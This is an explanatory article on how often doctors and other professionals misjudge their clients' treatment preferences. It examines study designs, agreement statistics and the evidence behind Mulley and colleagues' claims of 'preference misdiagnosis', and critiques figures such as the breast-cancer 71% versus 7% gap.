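# How often professionals misjudge what their clients want

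## What counts as misjudging a client's preference, and how it is measured

Doctors, lawyers, financial advisers and other professionals advise clients whose wishes they know only in part. Before recommending an operation or a settlement, they form an idea of what the client wants, which may come from what the client has said, from earlier clients, or from a guess about what anyone in that position would want. Researchers have tested how accurate these ideas are, mostly in medicine. There is less research on lawyers, and it is mainly qualitative.

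Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012) use the term "preference misdiagnosis" for a professional's wrong inference about what a client would choose if fully informed. *Patients' Preferences Matter*, their report for the British health charity the King's Fund, illustrates the error with Susan, a 78-year-old with heart failure who learns that she also has breast cancer. She dreads surgery, but her surgeon insists, and she has a mastectomy. The operation goes well and the pathologist confirms the cancer, but the surgeon has misjudged what Susan would have chosen. She later talks to a friend of her own age who had the same diagnosis and turned surgery down, reckoning that hormone therapy would slow the cancer and that she would probably die of something else first. Susan would have done the same if she had known of that option and the evidence for it.

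### Kinds of preference

A client can have several preferences within one decision, and a professional can judge one correctly and misjudge another. An outcome preference is how much the client values a result, such as longer life or, in a legal dispute, an apology. A treatment preference is which option the client wants. If a patient with a worn joint can have it replaced or go to physical therapy, her outcome preference is how she weighs years of low-level pain against a hard recovery, possible complications and much less pain afterwards. Her treatment preference is the operation or the therapy. Mulley and colleagues observe that patients usually find outcomes easier to talk about than treatments. Some never form a treatment preference and leave the choice to the doctor.

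Role preference is how much of the decision the client wants to make. Researchers usually measure it by asking clients to choose from a short list of roles. In *Decision-Making Preferences among Advanced Cancer Patients in a Palliative Setting in Jordan*, 40.5% of patients preferred to leave the decision to others, 35% wanted to share it and 24.5% wanted to make it themselves. Information preference is separate, and is how much the client wants to be told. Patients with Parkinson's disease in *Examining chronic care patient preferences for involvement in health-care decision making* were fairly consistent in wanting to exchange information and discuss the options, but varied in how much control they wanted over the decision. A physician who hears "you decide, doctor" has therefore learned little about how much the patient wants to know.

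Any of these preferences may change as the client learns more. A stated preference is what the client says they want now, while an informed preference is what they would choose after understanding the options and their likely results. The two differ most easily for treatments, because a preference for a treatment depends partly on beliefs about what it does. In an American study of patients having a narrowed heart artery opened for stable disease, nearly 90% believed that the procedure would lower their risk of a heart attack, despite definitive evidence that it would not. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), a journal article written by the same three people as the King's Fund report, cites that result and describes a reported treatment preference as an opinion based on what the patient knows at that moment.

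Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues (2012) argue in *Shared Decision Making* that patients who lack information cannot yet assess what is important to them, particularly when they have never experienced the outcomes they are considering. Even their outcome preferences may therefore be uninformed. Researchers can record a stated preference with a questionnaire, but they can only approximate an informed one, because hardly any patient is ever fully informed.

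### Four study designs

Four kinds of study are relevant to how well professionals know what clients want, and writers often cite their results together. Only one kind tests whether a professional has misjudged a particular client's preference.

In paired prediction, researchers ask a professional what a given client would answer, put the same question to the client, and compare the answers. Koot, Ottevanger and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of a patient decision aid on shared decision making*, did this within a Dutch trial on thyroid cancer. Patients said whether they would always accept a treatment that could prolong their life, whatever the side effects. Their physicians answered the same item for them, under the heading "Which preference does the patient have?". All the physicians had taken a five-hour course in shared decision-making, the practice of exchanging evidence and values with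 a patient before choosing together. They still misjudged 18 of the 57 patients compared, taking nine willing patients for unwilling and nine unwilling patients for willing. Because these errors cancelled out, the physicians' total matched the patients' total of 21 who agreed with the statement, and comparing only the totals would have shown no error.

Other researchers ask professionals what they would choose for themselves, or which treatment they favour, and compare the answers with those of clients, without asking the professionals to predict what clients want. Montgomery and Fahey review such studies in *How do patients' treatment preferences compare with those of clinicians?* In a Canadian study, patients with mild high blood pressure and family physicians considered the same hypothetical risks. At a 2% risk of heart disease or stroke over five years, 49% of the patients and 64% of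 the physicians would want drugs. At a 10% risk, the figures were 86% and 100%. In cancer, by contrast, patients were more willing to be treated. Those about to start chemotherapy would accept a harsh regimen for a 1% chance of cure, while the doctors, nurses and members of the public in the study wanted a chance of between 10% and 50%. Researchers can also compare how the two groups rank outcomes. For *A desirability of outcome ranking for adults with non-severe community-acquired pneumonia*, 25 physicians and 20 patients ranked nine possible courses of the illness, and their rankings differed on seven. Physicians considered death and a hospital stay worse than patients did, and patients considered the side effects of antibiotics worse than physicians did.

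A professional can prefer something different from a client without misjudging what the client wants. A physician who would take the tablets herself may know that her patient would rather not. *Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions* (Graus, Broekman and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians and patients with pancreatic cancer preferred different treatments in 37% of cases, but this figure does not show how many of those clinicians knew their patient disagreed. A physician can also share a patient's preference and still guess wrongly what it is. Differences in values cause errors when professionals assume that clients think as they do, but to show that, researchers would also have to ask professionals to predict what their clients want.

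In a group-estimate study, professionals guess what clients in general want. Hanamoto, Iino and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey Study of Patient‐Physician Communication and Treatment Decision‐Making Preference*, surveyed 220 Japanese patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and 120 blood specialists. They recruited the patients through a patients' association and the specialists through a website for doctors, so they could not match patients with their own physicians. Once the disease was stable, 50.5% of the patients wanted to decide together with their physician. Of the specialists, 35.0% thought patients preferred this, and another 31.7% thought patients wanted to make the final decision themselves after considering the physician's opinion, a role that was less popular among the patients.

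Such a result can reveal a shared misconception within a profession. However, the percentages are hard to compare because one is a share of patients and the other a share of doctors. If every specialist had correctly named the most common preference, 100% of specialists would have picked the shared role, against 50.5% of patients, and the gap would have looked very large even though no specialist was wrong. Samples can also be very small. *Development of instruments to measure the quality of breast cancer treatment decisions* (Lee and colleagues, 2010) is the source of a much-quoted gap between what patients with breast cancer want and what their doctors think they want. Its surveys drew on average 17 patients and 21 providers each.

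The remaining design is the before-and-after study, which follows clients' choices as they learn more, or compares informed clients with uninformed ones. Mulley and colleagues cite research on back surgery. Among patients with a herniated disc, which tends to improve without surgery, the share choosing an operation fell from 47% to 32% when they were fully informed. Among those with spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal that tends not to improve without surgery, the share rose from 29% to 39%. Mulley and colleagues treat the size of such a shift, in either direction, as an indication of how common preference misdiagnosis is.

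A drop of 15 percentage points means that at least 15 patients in every 100 would choose differently with better information, and more than 15 if some moved the opposite way. A surgeon who acted on patients' first wishes would therefore often operate on people who would later have declined. But to infer that surgeons misjudge their patients, we also need to know whether they act on first wishes or recognize that those wishes may change. A before-and-after study doesn't show this, because nobody asks the surgeon for a prediction.

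Paired prediction has its own weakness, because researchers normally check the professional's prediction against the client's stated preference. In the journal version of Susan's story, she accepts her doctor's advice that surgery is best. A researcher who had first asked the surgeon whether Susan would choose the operation, and then asked Susan, would have scored the surgeon as correct. To catch the error in full, a study would have to record the professional's prediction, inform the client thoroughly, and only then ask the client to choose. Montgomery and Fahey urged researchers to do part of this by recording patients' preferences before and after informing them, ahead of any real decision.

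### A worked example: 518 patients and their oncologists

Paired answers can be scored in several ways, which can give very different impressions. One example is a survey about a preference for information, *Characteristics of patients with advanced cancer preferring not to know prognosis*, by van der Velden, van Laarhoven and colleagues (2022). The researchers recruited patients at seven Dutch hospitals who had incurable cancer and an expected median survival of a year or less. Each patient answered yes or no to whether they wanted to know the likelihood of dying from the cancer within one year. The patient's oncologist, one of 54 in the study, answered the same question about the patient. The researchers had both answers for 518 patients.

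| | Patient did not want to know | Patient wanted to know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician thought the patient did not want to know | 81 | 153 | 234 |
| Physician thought the patient wanted to know | 80 | 204 | 284 |
| Total | 161 | 357 | 518 |

Percent agreement is the share of pairs in which the two answers match. Here, 81 + 204 = 285 of 518 pairs match, or 55%. This figure is hard to interpret on its own because, with only two possible answers, guessing would also produce many matches.

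The expected chance agreement is the number of matches there would be, on average, if the physicians' 234 "does not want to know" and 284 "wants to know" answers were assigned to patients at random. Of the 518 patients, 161 did not want to know and 357 did. About 72.7 of the "does not want to know" answers (234 × 161/518) would therefore be correct, as would about 195.7 of the "wants to know" answers (284 × 357/518). Together that makes about 268.5 matches, or 51.8% of the total.

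Kappa measures how far the real agreement rises above that level, as a fraction of the furthest it could rise:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.550 − 0.518) / (1 − 0.518) = 0.066

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The oncologists judged about 16.5 more patients correctly than the shuffled answers did, out of a possible 249.5 more. Van der Velden and colleagues class any kappa under 0.20 as poor. By comparison, the kappa between patients' preferred and actual roles in the Jordanian study was 0.69. The Dutch oncologists' advantage over chance could be luck. If their answers had carried no information, the probability of a departure from chance at least this large would be about 0.11, according to a standard chi-squared test on the four counts.

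An oncologist's opinion also revealed little about what a patient wanted. Of the 234 patients whose physicians thought they did not want the figure, 35% did not want it, compared with 31% of all 518 patients. Knowing the oncologist's opinion would have changed an outsider's estimate of that likelihood by less than four percentage points.

Kappa treats all errors alike, so researchers also look for directional bias, a tendency to err more in one direction. The physicians thought that 234 patients (45%) would rather not know, but only 161 (31%) said so. They wrongly thought that 153 patients did not want to hear the figure and that 80 did. Most of the errors were therefore about patients who wanted to know. Yet the physicians misjudged a larger share of the patients who did not want to know (50%, against 43% of those who did), because that group was smaller. A group comparison would have detected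 the 14-point difference in the totals but missed most of the 233 individual errors, since errors in opposite directions offset each other.

Some of those errors probably come from how the researchers asked the question. Physicians could not answer "I don't know", so a doctor with no idea had to guess, and some may have had little contact with the patient. Patients also had to answer yes or no, though many seem to have been ambivalent. On average, those who preferred not to know the one-year risk still agreed more strongly with reasons for wanting complete information about their illness than with reasons for wanting limited information. The wording mattered too, since 31% did not want the one-year risk but only 25% would have refused a general estimate of life expectancy. The oncologists' guesses are still a poor basis for deciding what to say, but the kappa of 0.066 partly reflects doctors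 not having asked, rather than having misunderstood the answer.

A harder standard than chance is the best constant guess, which is the score from giving the most common answer for everybody. If the oncologists had assumed that every patient wanted to know the figure, they would have been right in 357 cases (69%), 72 more than they got right by judging each patient individually. However, this rule depends on knowing that most patients want the figure, which the oncologists may not have known.

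The rule's kappa, though, is exactly zero, because it gives the same answer for every patient and so agrees with their preferences only as often as chance would. All 161 of its errors involve patients who did not want to know. Van der Velden and colleagues warn that an unwanted prognosis may cause psychological harm, and that withholding a wanted one interferes with decisions about treatment and the end of life. A physician choosing between the rule and her own judgement would have to weigh those harms against each other, and neither percent agreement nor kappa includes that weighting.

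## The view that misjudgement is common and goes unnoticed

The Dutch researchers discovered the oncologists' wrong guesses by asking doctor and patient the same question, which nobody does in ordinary practice. Mulley and colleagues argue that doctors in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and elsewhere often misjudge what their patients want and hardly ever find out.

Their argument starts from how doctors choose treatments. Medical students learn to take great pains over the diagnosis, on the understanding that the right treatment follows from it. Mulley and colleagues write this as T = f(D), meaning that treatment is a function of diagnosis. They would replace it with

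T = f(DM, DP)

Here DM stands for the medical diagnosis and DP for the "preference diagnosis", the doctor's judgement of the patient's informed preference. The formula is only shorthand for the idea that two patients with the same disease can need different treatments, so a doctor who has identified the disease correctly may still recommend the wrong operation. Mulley and colleagues think treating the two diagnoses as equally important is closer to the truth than letting the medical one dominate.

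On this account, doctors overrate their skill at diagnosing patients' preferences because it seems to take only getting to know the patient a little. They train for years in medical diagnosis but hardly at all in diagnosing preferences. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* lists some habits that mislead them. A doctor may ask herself what she would do, or what she would advise a relative to do, although the patient may weigh the side effects differently. She may also favour the treatment she specializes in, or the one her hospital performs most often. This is plausible, but Mulley and colleagues cite no survey of how good doctors think they are at judging preferences. They do give their impression, without measurements, that audiences of doctors barely react to data on such errors.

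### Why nobody reports the errors

To explain why such misjudgements go unnoticed, Mulley and colleagues compare Susan, the 78-year-old who regretted her mastectomy, with Linda, who is 58. Linda's surgery for breast cancer also goes well, but the pathologist finds no cancer in the tissue. Someone had mixed up her biopsy results. The hospital investigates at once, identifies the staff responsible and changes its procedures, while Linda considers suing. Neither woman needed her operation, but nothing happens in Susan's case. She keeps her regret to herself, and her surgeon has a successful operation on record and no reason to suspect a mistake.

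Doctors also face few penalties for misjudging what their patients want. Mulley and colleagues cite research showing that diagnostic errors are the most common reason for lawsuits against doctors, whereas a preference misdiagnosis leads to no malpractice claim. They wrote in 2012 that English law let a doctor select a treatment and ask for consent without telling the patient about the alternatives. They contrast this with business, where an executive who misreads customers may go bankrupt.

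If misjudged patients don't complain, a doctor can't tell from a lack of complaints whether she judges her patients well, because well-judged operations also produce none. This explains how a high error rate could persist unnoticed, but finding out whether the rate is high requires measurement.

### The proposal to measure accuracy

Mulley and colleagues want the NHS to measure how often doctors get preferences wrong and to publish the results. A small random sample of patients would take part just after choosing a treatment with their doctor, before it started. Each patient would get a crash course in the possible benefits and harms of every option, probably from a decision aid, which is a leaflet, video or program that explains the options and helps patients weigh them. Staff would check what the patient had understood and then ask, "Have you changed your mind?" A yes would mean that the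 doctor had made a preference misdiagnosis, but that there was still time to correct it. The error rate would be the share of patients who changed their minds.

Mulley and colleagues propose that doctors hear about their own errors immediately, and that hospitals discuss them as they now discuss unexpected deaths. The rate of these errors would appear on scorecards at every level of the NHS, from policy-makers to individual doctors. Doctors would also get statistics on what patients with each condition tend to want, as a starting point to refine in conversation. Mulley and colleagues also suggest adding a four-letter code to each patient's record, modelled on a personality test, which could show, for instance, whether the patient values quality of life above length of life. They admit that nobody has tried this. Measuring the errors would require new information systems and doctors willing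 to start a test of their own decisions.

It would also require a great many decision aids, in which two of the three authors declared an interest. Mulley received consulting fees from the Informed Medical Decisions Foundation, an American non-profit, for designing them, and royalties from a company that distributes them. Elwyn founded a group that produces free one-page comparisons of treatments, was a director of a consultancy that trains people in shared decision-making, and advised another supplier of decision support. Trimble declared his work as a consultant on innovation. These interests are a reason to look at how the authors selected and described the results they quote, though they do not make those results wrong.

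Other researchers also hoped that measurement would change behaviour. Sepucha and Belkora (2010), in *Importance of Decision Quality in Breast Cancer Care*, suggested that cancer centres might worry more about their decisions if they knew that fewer than half of their patients understood a basic fact about survival. But most of the instruments that researchers have built don't measure doctors' accuracy. Those described in the Health Decision Sciences Center's *Decision Quality* score how much patients know and whether their treatment matches their goals. CollaboRATE has three questions about how much effort staff made to explain the patient's health issues, listen to what mattered most to the patient and take it into account. Smith, in *Patients harmed by misdiagnosed preferences*, reports CollaboRATE scores from 4 to 84 out of 100. Neither approach involves asking doctors to predict a patient's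 choice, or asking patients who have just learned more whether they want to reconsider.

### Patients who changed their minds

Mulley and colleagues think their clearest and most direct evidence comes from studies in which better-informed patients chose differently. They describe a review that pooled 11 trials and several studies of single conditions. The table gives three of the single-condition studies and a trial on chemotherapy that Sepucha and Belkora describe.

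| Decision | Design | Without the added information | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery for abnormal bleeding from the uterus | Randomized trial in Britain | 48% had surgery | 38% |
| Bypass surgery or artery-opening for stable angina (chest pain) | Randomized trial in Toronto | 75% wanted it | 58% |
| Blood test to screen for prostate cancer | Study of a video and brief discussion | 98% chose it | 50% |
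| Chemotherapy for early breast cancer | Randomized trial | 87% chose it | 57% |

In the randomized trials, chance decided who received the extra help, so the help probably caused the differences. In the bleeding trial, however, women received an interview to clarify what they wanted as well as information, and the interview may account for some of the fall. The Toronto result is striking because doctors there already performed heart surgery at half of New York's rate. The decision aid in that trial came from the foundation that Mulley advises. It explained, among other things, that surgery can improve long-term survival but lower short-term survival, so a patient who most wanted to attend a daughter's wedding in six months might decline it.

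The largest claim about surgery rests on weaker evidence. Surgery for benign prostate disease can relieve urinary symptoms, but it leaves many men with a form of sexual dysfunction. In an observational study, 40% fewer men preferred surgery once they understood this trade-off. The men had not been randomly assigned to learn about it, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. In a footnote, Mulley and colleagues add that a later randomized trial produced the same 40% reduction but was too small for statistical significance. In a subsequent British trial, informed men were more likely to choose surgery, but that trial was also too small to be conclusive. When Mulley and colleagues repeated the 40% figure in their journal article six months later, they left out the study's design and both later trials.

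Informing patients does not always reduce demand for treatment. In the back surgery study, which Mulley helped conduct, informed patients chose surgery less often if they had a herniated disc and more often if they had spinal stenosis. Mulley and colleagues use this to argue that the purpose of correcting misdiagnoses is to give patients what they would want, and that savings are a welcome side effect. They still expect savings, because far more of the studies they know of show demand falling than rising.

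In their joint replacement example, expert physicians in Canada identified candidates for a new hip or knee from medical information alone. After a standardized conversation about the treatment and its results, only 8–15% of those candidates wanted the operation. Committees often base clinical guidelines on this sort of expert opinion, and such a guideline could recommend surgery to many people who would refuse it. The study is good evidence that medical suitability is a poor guide to what a patient wants. It cannot show that the physicians misjudged anyone's wishes, because the researchers had asked them not to consider wishes.

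Mulley and colleagues also list studies under the heading that doctors do not understand which outcomes patients prefer. They report that elderly people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, are far more wary of blood thinners than doctors think. Patients facing end-stage dementia valued continued life less than doctors believed, and 22% preferred less intensive care after being prompted to consider their values. A short video led 10% more patients with advanced cancer to prefer avoiding resuscitation and 13% more to prefer avoiding a ventilator. These percentages are again changes in patients' choices. Mulley and colleagues give figures for what doctors think patients want only for breast cancer.

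### Where the 71% and the 7% come from

Mulley and colleagues report that only 7% of patients with breast cancer consider keeping the breast a top priority, whereas doctors believe 71% do. They also report that 59% of patients considering chemotherapy rate living as long as possible a top priority, whereas doctors believe 96% do. They cite small surveys in a 2010 paper by Clara Lee and others.

*Decision Making About Breast Cancer Treatment* (Lee, Levin and Sepucha, 2008), a conference abstract from the same team, gives the size of each survey. For surgery, 14 providers and 15 patients answered. For adjuvant therapy (further treatment after surgery, such as chemotherapy), 27 providers and 17 patients did. All four percentages fit these numbers: 10 of 14 providers is 71% and one of 15 patients is 7%, while 26 of 27 providers is 96% and 10 of 17 patients is 59%. The average sample sizes in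 the 2010 paper differ slightly from those in the abstract, so a few people may have joined or dropped out. Still, the famous gap between 71% and 7% seems to rest on about 29 people.

Participants also answered a different question from the one the claim implies. Patients, all survivors of breast cancer, and providers rated a list of facts and goals by their importance to patients' decisions, then picked the three most important. The Health Decision Sciences Center, where the work continued, presents the percentages as the share of each group that put a goal in its top three. So 71% is the share of providers who put keeping the breast in their top three, not their estimate of the share of patients who would.

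The share of providers who pick a goal can differ greatly from the share of patients they expect to pick it. The surgery list had eight goals, so if everyone picked three, each goal would appear on an average of 37.5% of the lists. A provider who thought 40% of women would pick keeping the breast could reasonably include it in her own three. If every provider thought the same, all of them would pick it, even though none believed that most patients would.

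The providers and patients did disagree. The samples were small, so the standard 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 42% to 92% for the providers and from 0.2% to 32% for the patients. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but its size is very uncertain. The gap is also a selected example. Across the three surveys, on surgery, reconstruction and adjuvant therapy, Lee and her two co-authors found that ratings differed on 10 of 27 goals. Surveys this small would miss many real differences, but these results do not support a general claim that providers and patients want opposite things.

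A woman may still care about a goal that she leaves out of her top three. The Health Decision Sciences Center found that patients who felt strongly about keeping their breast were more likely to have surgery that preserved it. Mulley and colleagues make a similar mistake about breast reconstruction. They write that no doctor thought avoiding a prosthesis was important to patients, while 35% of patients thought it was. In the 2008 abstract, 28% of providers and 77% of patients rated it very or extremely important. The zero probably means that no provider put it in their top three. Providers still underrated this goal by a wide margin, but some knew that it mattered.

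Later versions of the claim moved further from the survey. Mulley and colleagues once describe the 7% correctly, as women who placed keeping the breast among their top three priorities. In Smith's report of a talk by Mulley, the claim was that three quarters of surgeons think losing a breast is the main anxiety of women with breast cancer, and that 7% of women agree. This version replaced the survey's providers with surgeons and turned one of three important goals into the main anxiety. Even a real gap in priorities need not lead to the wrong operation. In *Measuring decision quality*, Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues (2012) found that 89% of patients in a much larger sample had the surgery that their goals predicted.

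### Differences between regions

Mulley and colleagues also cite regional differences in the amount of care people receive as evidence. In England in 2010, the rate of artery-opening procedures for stable heart disease ranged from just over 10 to just under 100 per 100,000 people across local NHS bodies. Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, pays for about three times as much care per head in Miami as in Minneapolis.

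They divide this variation into five sources: failures to deliver treatments that everyone agrees are effective, doctors' disagreements about what treatments do, real differences in patients' preferences, preference misdiagnoses, and differences in health. Three of these they judge to be small. Treatments of agreed effectiveness account for only about 15% of health spending. People in Miami cannot plausibly be three times as ill as people in Minneapolis. As for preferences, one study found little regional difference in how much patients wanted to see specialists or have tests. Another found a regional difference in the wish for joint replacement, but a much larger gap between what patients wanted and what doctors thought they should want. What remains is approximately

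total variation ≈ variation from doctors' beliefs about treatments + variation from preference misdiagnoses

Mulley and colleagues concede that nobody can calculate the two shares, but say that misdiagnosis would be a serious problem whether it made up 20% of the total or 80%. To show that misdiagnosis's share is not close to zero, they point out that disagreements about treatments should fade as evidence accumulates. In 2007 a large trial showed that opening narrowed arteries in patients with stable heart disease prevented no more deaths or heart attacks than the best drug treatment. But the nearly tenfold difference in England dates from 2010.

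That argument assumes that doctors accept new evidence and act on it promptly, and many may not. The authors' explanation of the variation is also a problem for it. They think doctors do more where there are more beds, machines and specialists, partly because both doctors and patients prefer action to waiting. As they suggest, these pressures may have more effect when a patient's wishes are uncertain. But a doctor can admit a patient because a bed is free without misjudging what the patient wants.

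Regional data cannot show how often doctors misdiagnose. If doctors everywhere made the same mistakes equally often, misdiagnosis would add nothing to the differences between regions. Mulley and colleagues recognize this, warning that giving every patient the same standard treatment would remove the variation but leave the misdiagnoses in place.

### What a change of mind says about the doctor

The studies of informed patients are therefore the strongest part of the case, but it is difficult to infer a doctor's mistake from a patient's change of mind. Mulley and colleagues conclude from the fall in demand for prostate surgery that surgeons had dramatically overestimated how much men wanted relief from their symptoms. Their figures, however, record what the men chose, not what surgeons believed the men wanted.

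Suppose a woman with heavy bleeding asks for a hysterectomy but would withdraw the request if she knew more. One doctor agrees to operate because he believes she would want the operation however much she knew. Another suspects she would change her mind, but has only ten minutes and does as she asks. A third recommends surgery on medical grounds and never considers her wishes. Only the first doctor has misread her. Yet all three would produce the same result in a trial, and a researcher who counted misdiagnoses by asking patients whether they had changed their minds would count one against each doctor.

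Sometimes the patient is clearly the one who is mistaken. Smith reports a study of 89 people with angina who were waiting for bypass surgery. Three quarters thought every episode of pain was a small heart attack. When someone explained what angina is, and that steadily increasing exercise would probably reduce it, about half decided against the operation. Before that explanation, a surgeon who said these patients wanted surgery would have been right.

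Mulley and colleagues can reply that their definition concerns the patient's informed preference, so an accurate report of an uninformed wish doesn't count as a correct diagnosis. They say that a doctor who hears a clear request should treat it as strong but inconclusive evidence, and keep talking if she doubts that the patient understands. A surgeon who operates on the request alone is assuming that the patient would still want the operation if she were better informed, and if she would not, he has got the diagnosis wrong. The doctor who never considered the woman's wishes has no better excuse, just as failing to look for a tumour does not excuse missing it. In both cases the patient has the same unwanted operation.

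This is a good reply to the charge that the studies are irrelevant, and it supports the claim that many patients receive treatment they would decline if they knew more. It gives much less support to another claim by Mulley and colleagues, that doctors are unskilled at working out what patients want. The difference affects the remedy, because feedback and statistics on patients' preferences might help a doctor who guessed wrongly, but a doctor who suspected the truth needs more time, or someone else to inform the patient.

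Under this definition, the error rate also depends on the quality of the information patients receive. As Mulley and colleagues note, patients react differently to a 97% chance of surviving an operation than to a 3% chance of dying in it. If a decision aid favoured one option, its wording would change some patients' minds, and the proposed scorecards would count those changes as misjudgements by the doctor.

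## The view that most clients get treatment that fits their goals

Mulley and colleagues may be exaggerating the problem. Many of the studies cited as evidence that doctors misread patients only compare what doctors and patients would choose for themselves. And a doctor who guesses wrongly about a patient can still provide the right treatment, since the patient usually has a say in it. In surveys of women who had surgery for early breast cancer, about nine in ten had the operation that fit their goals. All the evidence for this view comes from medicine.

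### What doctors would choose for themselves

In 2001, Montgomery and Fahey reviewed comparisons of the treatments that doctors and patients prefer. They found that the two groups often differed, but that the size and direction of the difference varied between illnesses. They collected examples rather than trying to find every study, and most of the examples were about hypothetical choices. The only one about a real decision found little difference. In that study, 16 of 52 pregnant doctors in Britain had a caesarean section, compared with 14 of 52 similar women who were not doctors.

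Doctors also disagree with one another. In a British survey about drugs for high blood pressure, hospital consultants would take them if five years of treatment saved one life for every 100 people treated. General practitioners wanted one life saved for every 50, and nurses and members of the public one for every 33. A patient who shares the public's threshold wants a larger benefit than either kind of doctor would, but either doctor could find this out by asking.

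Later reviewers have relied heavily on discrete choice experiments. In these, researchers ask people to choose repeatedly between made-up treatments that differ in several features, and calculate from the choices how much each feature matters. A patient with HIV might choose between a drug that prolongs life as much as possible but makes the disease obvious to others, and one that prolongs life less but keeps the disease hidden.

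Harrison, Milbers and colleagues (2017), in *Do patients and health care providers have discordant preferences*, reviewed 38 papers that gave the same experiment to patients and health professionals. They report mixed results in 28 analyses, disagreement in 12 and agreement in only 4. The total is 44 because some papers contained more than one analysis, as a table in their 2016 poster, *Is there concordance between patient and physicians for aspects of treatment*, shows.

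Few of those papers tested whether professionals could tell what patients wanted. Harrison and colleagues give the breakdown in a conference abstract, *Is there evidence for concordance between patient and physicians* (2016). Researchers asked professionals to choose for themselves in 26% of the papers, for their patients in 24%, and for a standardized patient in 21%. Only 11%, or about four papers, asked professionals to predict what patients would choose. Choosing for a patient is closer to predicting than choosing for oneself is, but a doctor may choose what she thinks is best while knowing the patient would pick something else. Harrison and colleagues nevertheless write in their poster that differing preferences lead to "preference misdiagnosis".

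*Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* (Zhang, He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) covers 37 studies, including 20 experiments that allowed the reviewers to compare doctors' and patients' rankings. Where the two groups ranked a side effect differently, doctors ranked it higher in 25 of 38 cases. Patients more often gave the higher rank to features of the treatment process, such as the dosing schedule (11 of 16). Patients ranked health benefits higher in 11 cases and doctors in 9. Zhang and colleagues conclude that patients care more about these benefits, but chance would produce about the same split. Individual studies also conflict. In one experiment on melanoma, doctors and patients had the same preferences, while in another, doctors cared most about side effects and patients about survival.

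Averages also hide how much patients differ. In a Canadian study that Zhang and colleagues include, 40 doctors and 153 patients gave the smallest improvement in survival that would justify five years of a hormone treatment for breast cancer. More than 80% of the doctors chose a figure between 1% and 5%. Among the patients, 30% would accept less than 1%, while 17% wanted more than 20%. A doctor who assumed that patients shared her threshold would often be wrong, because it would be too high for some and too low for others.

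A doctor may also differ from a patient because she knows more about the outcome. Montgomery and Fahey describe a study in which people rated life with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste, on a scale where 1 is full health. Patients who had a colostomy after rectal cancer gave it an average of 0.92, and doctors gave it 0.91. Patients who had received radiotherapy instead gave it 0.80, but there were only 11 of them. The people with colostomies may also have adapted to a life they would once have dreaded. Still, the doctors may have been closer than the radiotherapy patients to what patients would want once they understood the outcome, if that is the standard.

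### Doctors who predicted patients' choices

*Evaluating the concordance of physician judgments and patient preferences on AIDS/HIV therapy* (Mühlbacher, Stoll and colleagues, 2013) did ask for predictions, and the result was encouraging. In the study, 131 German doctors took a discrete choice experiment that 218 patients had already completed, but the doctors answered the question "What would your patient choose?" The table shows how much each feature mattered, with the most important feature set at 10.

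| Feature of the treatment | Patients' choices | Doctors' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Disease not obvious to others | 10 | 10 |
| Less frequent diarrhoea and nausea | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Able to take part in social life | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Greatest increase in life expectancy | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| No more than three tablets a day | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Long-term side effects unlikely | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The doctors' ranking was nearly the same as the patients'. In the same survey, 94% of the doctors rated their knowledge of patients' preferences as good or very good. Mulley and colleagues think doctors overrate this skill, but these doctors had some reason for their confidence. Their predictions were less accurate for some items in a separate list of 26. For example, patients rated the importance of avoiding drug resistance at 90 out of 100, but the doctors predicted 60.

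The doctors were probably better informed than most. Mühlbacher and colleagues sought out doctors who treated many people with HIV, and only about a third of those they contacted took part. A drug company, Janssen-Cilag, paid for the study and employed one of its authors. The doctors also weren't asked to predict what the patients in the study wanted. They showed that they knew what patients with HIV want on average, which is easier than knowing what a particular patient wants.

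Recent research has added few such comparisons. *Patient, Physician, and Caregiver Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatment* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found 18 discrete choice experiments, only three of which included both patients and doctors.

### Matching breast surgery to patients' goals

Other researchers ask whether patients got a treatment that suited them, rather than whether doctors guessed what they wanted. Most women with early breast cancer can choose between a mastectomy, which removes the breast, and a lumpectomy, which removes the tumour and is usually followed by radiation. Women live equally long after either, so the better choice depends on what each woman cares about.

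Sepucha and colleagues asked survivors at four American cancer centres to rate goals, such as keeping the breast, from 0 to 10. They then used logistic regression, a statistical method that here estimates the probability *p* that a woman with particular ratings had a mastectomy:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁ × (keep breast) + *b*₂ × (remove breast for peace of mind) + *b*₃ × (avoid radiation) + *b*₄ × (cancer stage)

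The method finds the values of *a* and the *b*s that best fit the operations the women had. Each extra point for removing the breast for peace of mind multiplied the odds of a mastectomy by 1.88. An extra point for avoiding radiation multiplied them by 1.23, and one for keeping the breast by 0.79. A woman's treatment counts as a match if *p* is at least 0.5 and she had a mastectomy, or if *p* is below 0.5 and she had a lumpectomy. The concordance score is the percentage of women whose treatment matches.

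Sepucha and colleagues found that 89% of women had the treatment that matched their goals. The study excluded women who needed a mastectomy after a lumpectomy, since they no longer had a choice. Of the 383 who remained, 272 had a lumpectomy, so predicting a lumpectomy for everyone would have been right 71% of the time. The kappa for goals and treatment, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.75 when calculated from the published percentages. It was 0.066 for the Dutch oncologists who guessed whether patients wanted to know their prognosis. These are different decisions, but a large difference is not surprising, because a patient who feels strongly about keeping her breast can say so, whatever her surgeon had assumed.

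Lee, Belkora and colleagues (2011), in *The Quality of Decisions About Breast Cancer Surgery*, found a similar score of 90.9% in a separate survey of 266 women. Treatment matched goals for 93.7% of the women whose goals pointed to a lumpectomy, but for only 82.8% of those whose goals pointed to a mastectomy. Of the women surveyed, 86.1% reported that staff had mentioned the advantages of lumpectomy, and 50.4% reported that staff had mentioned those of mastectomy.

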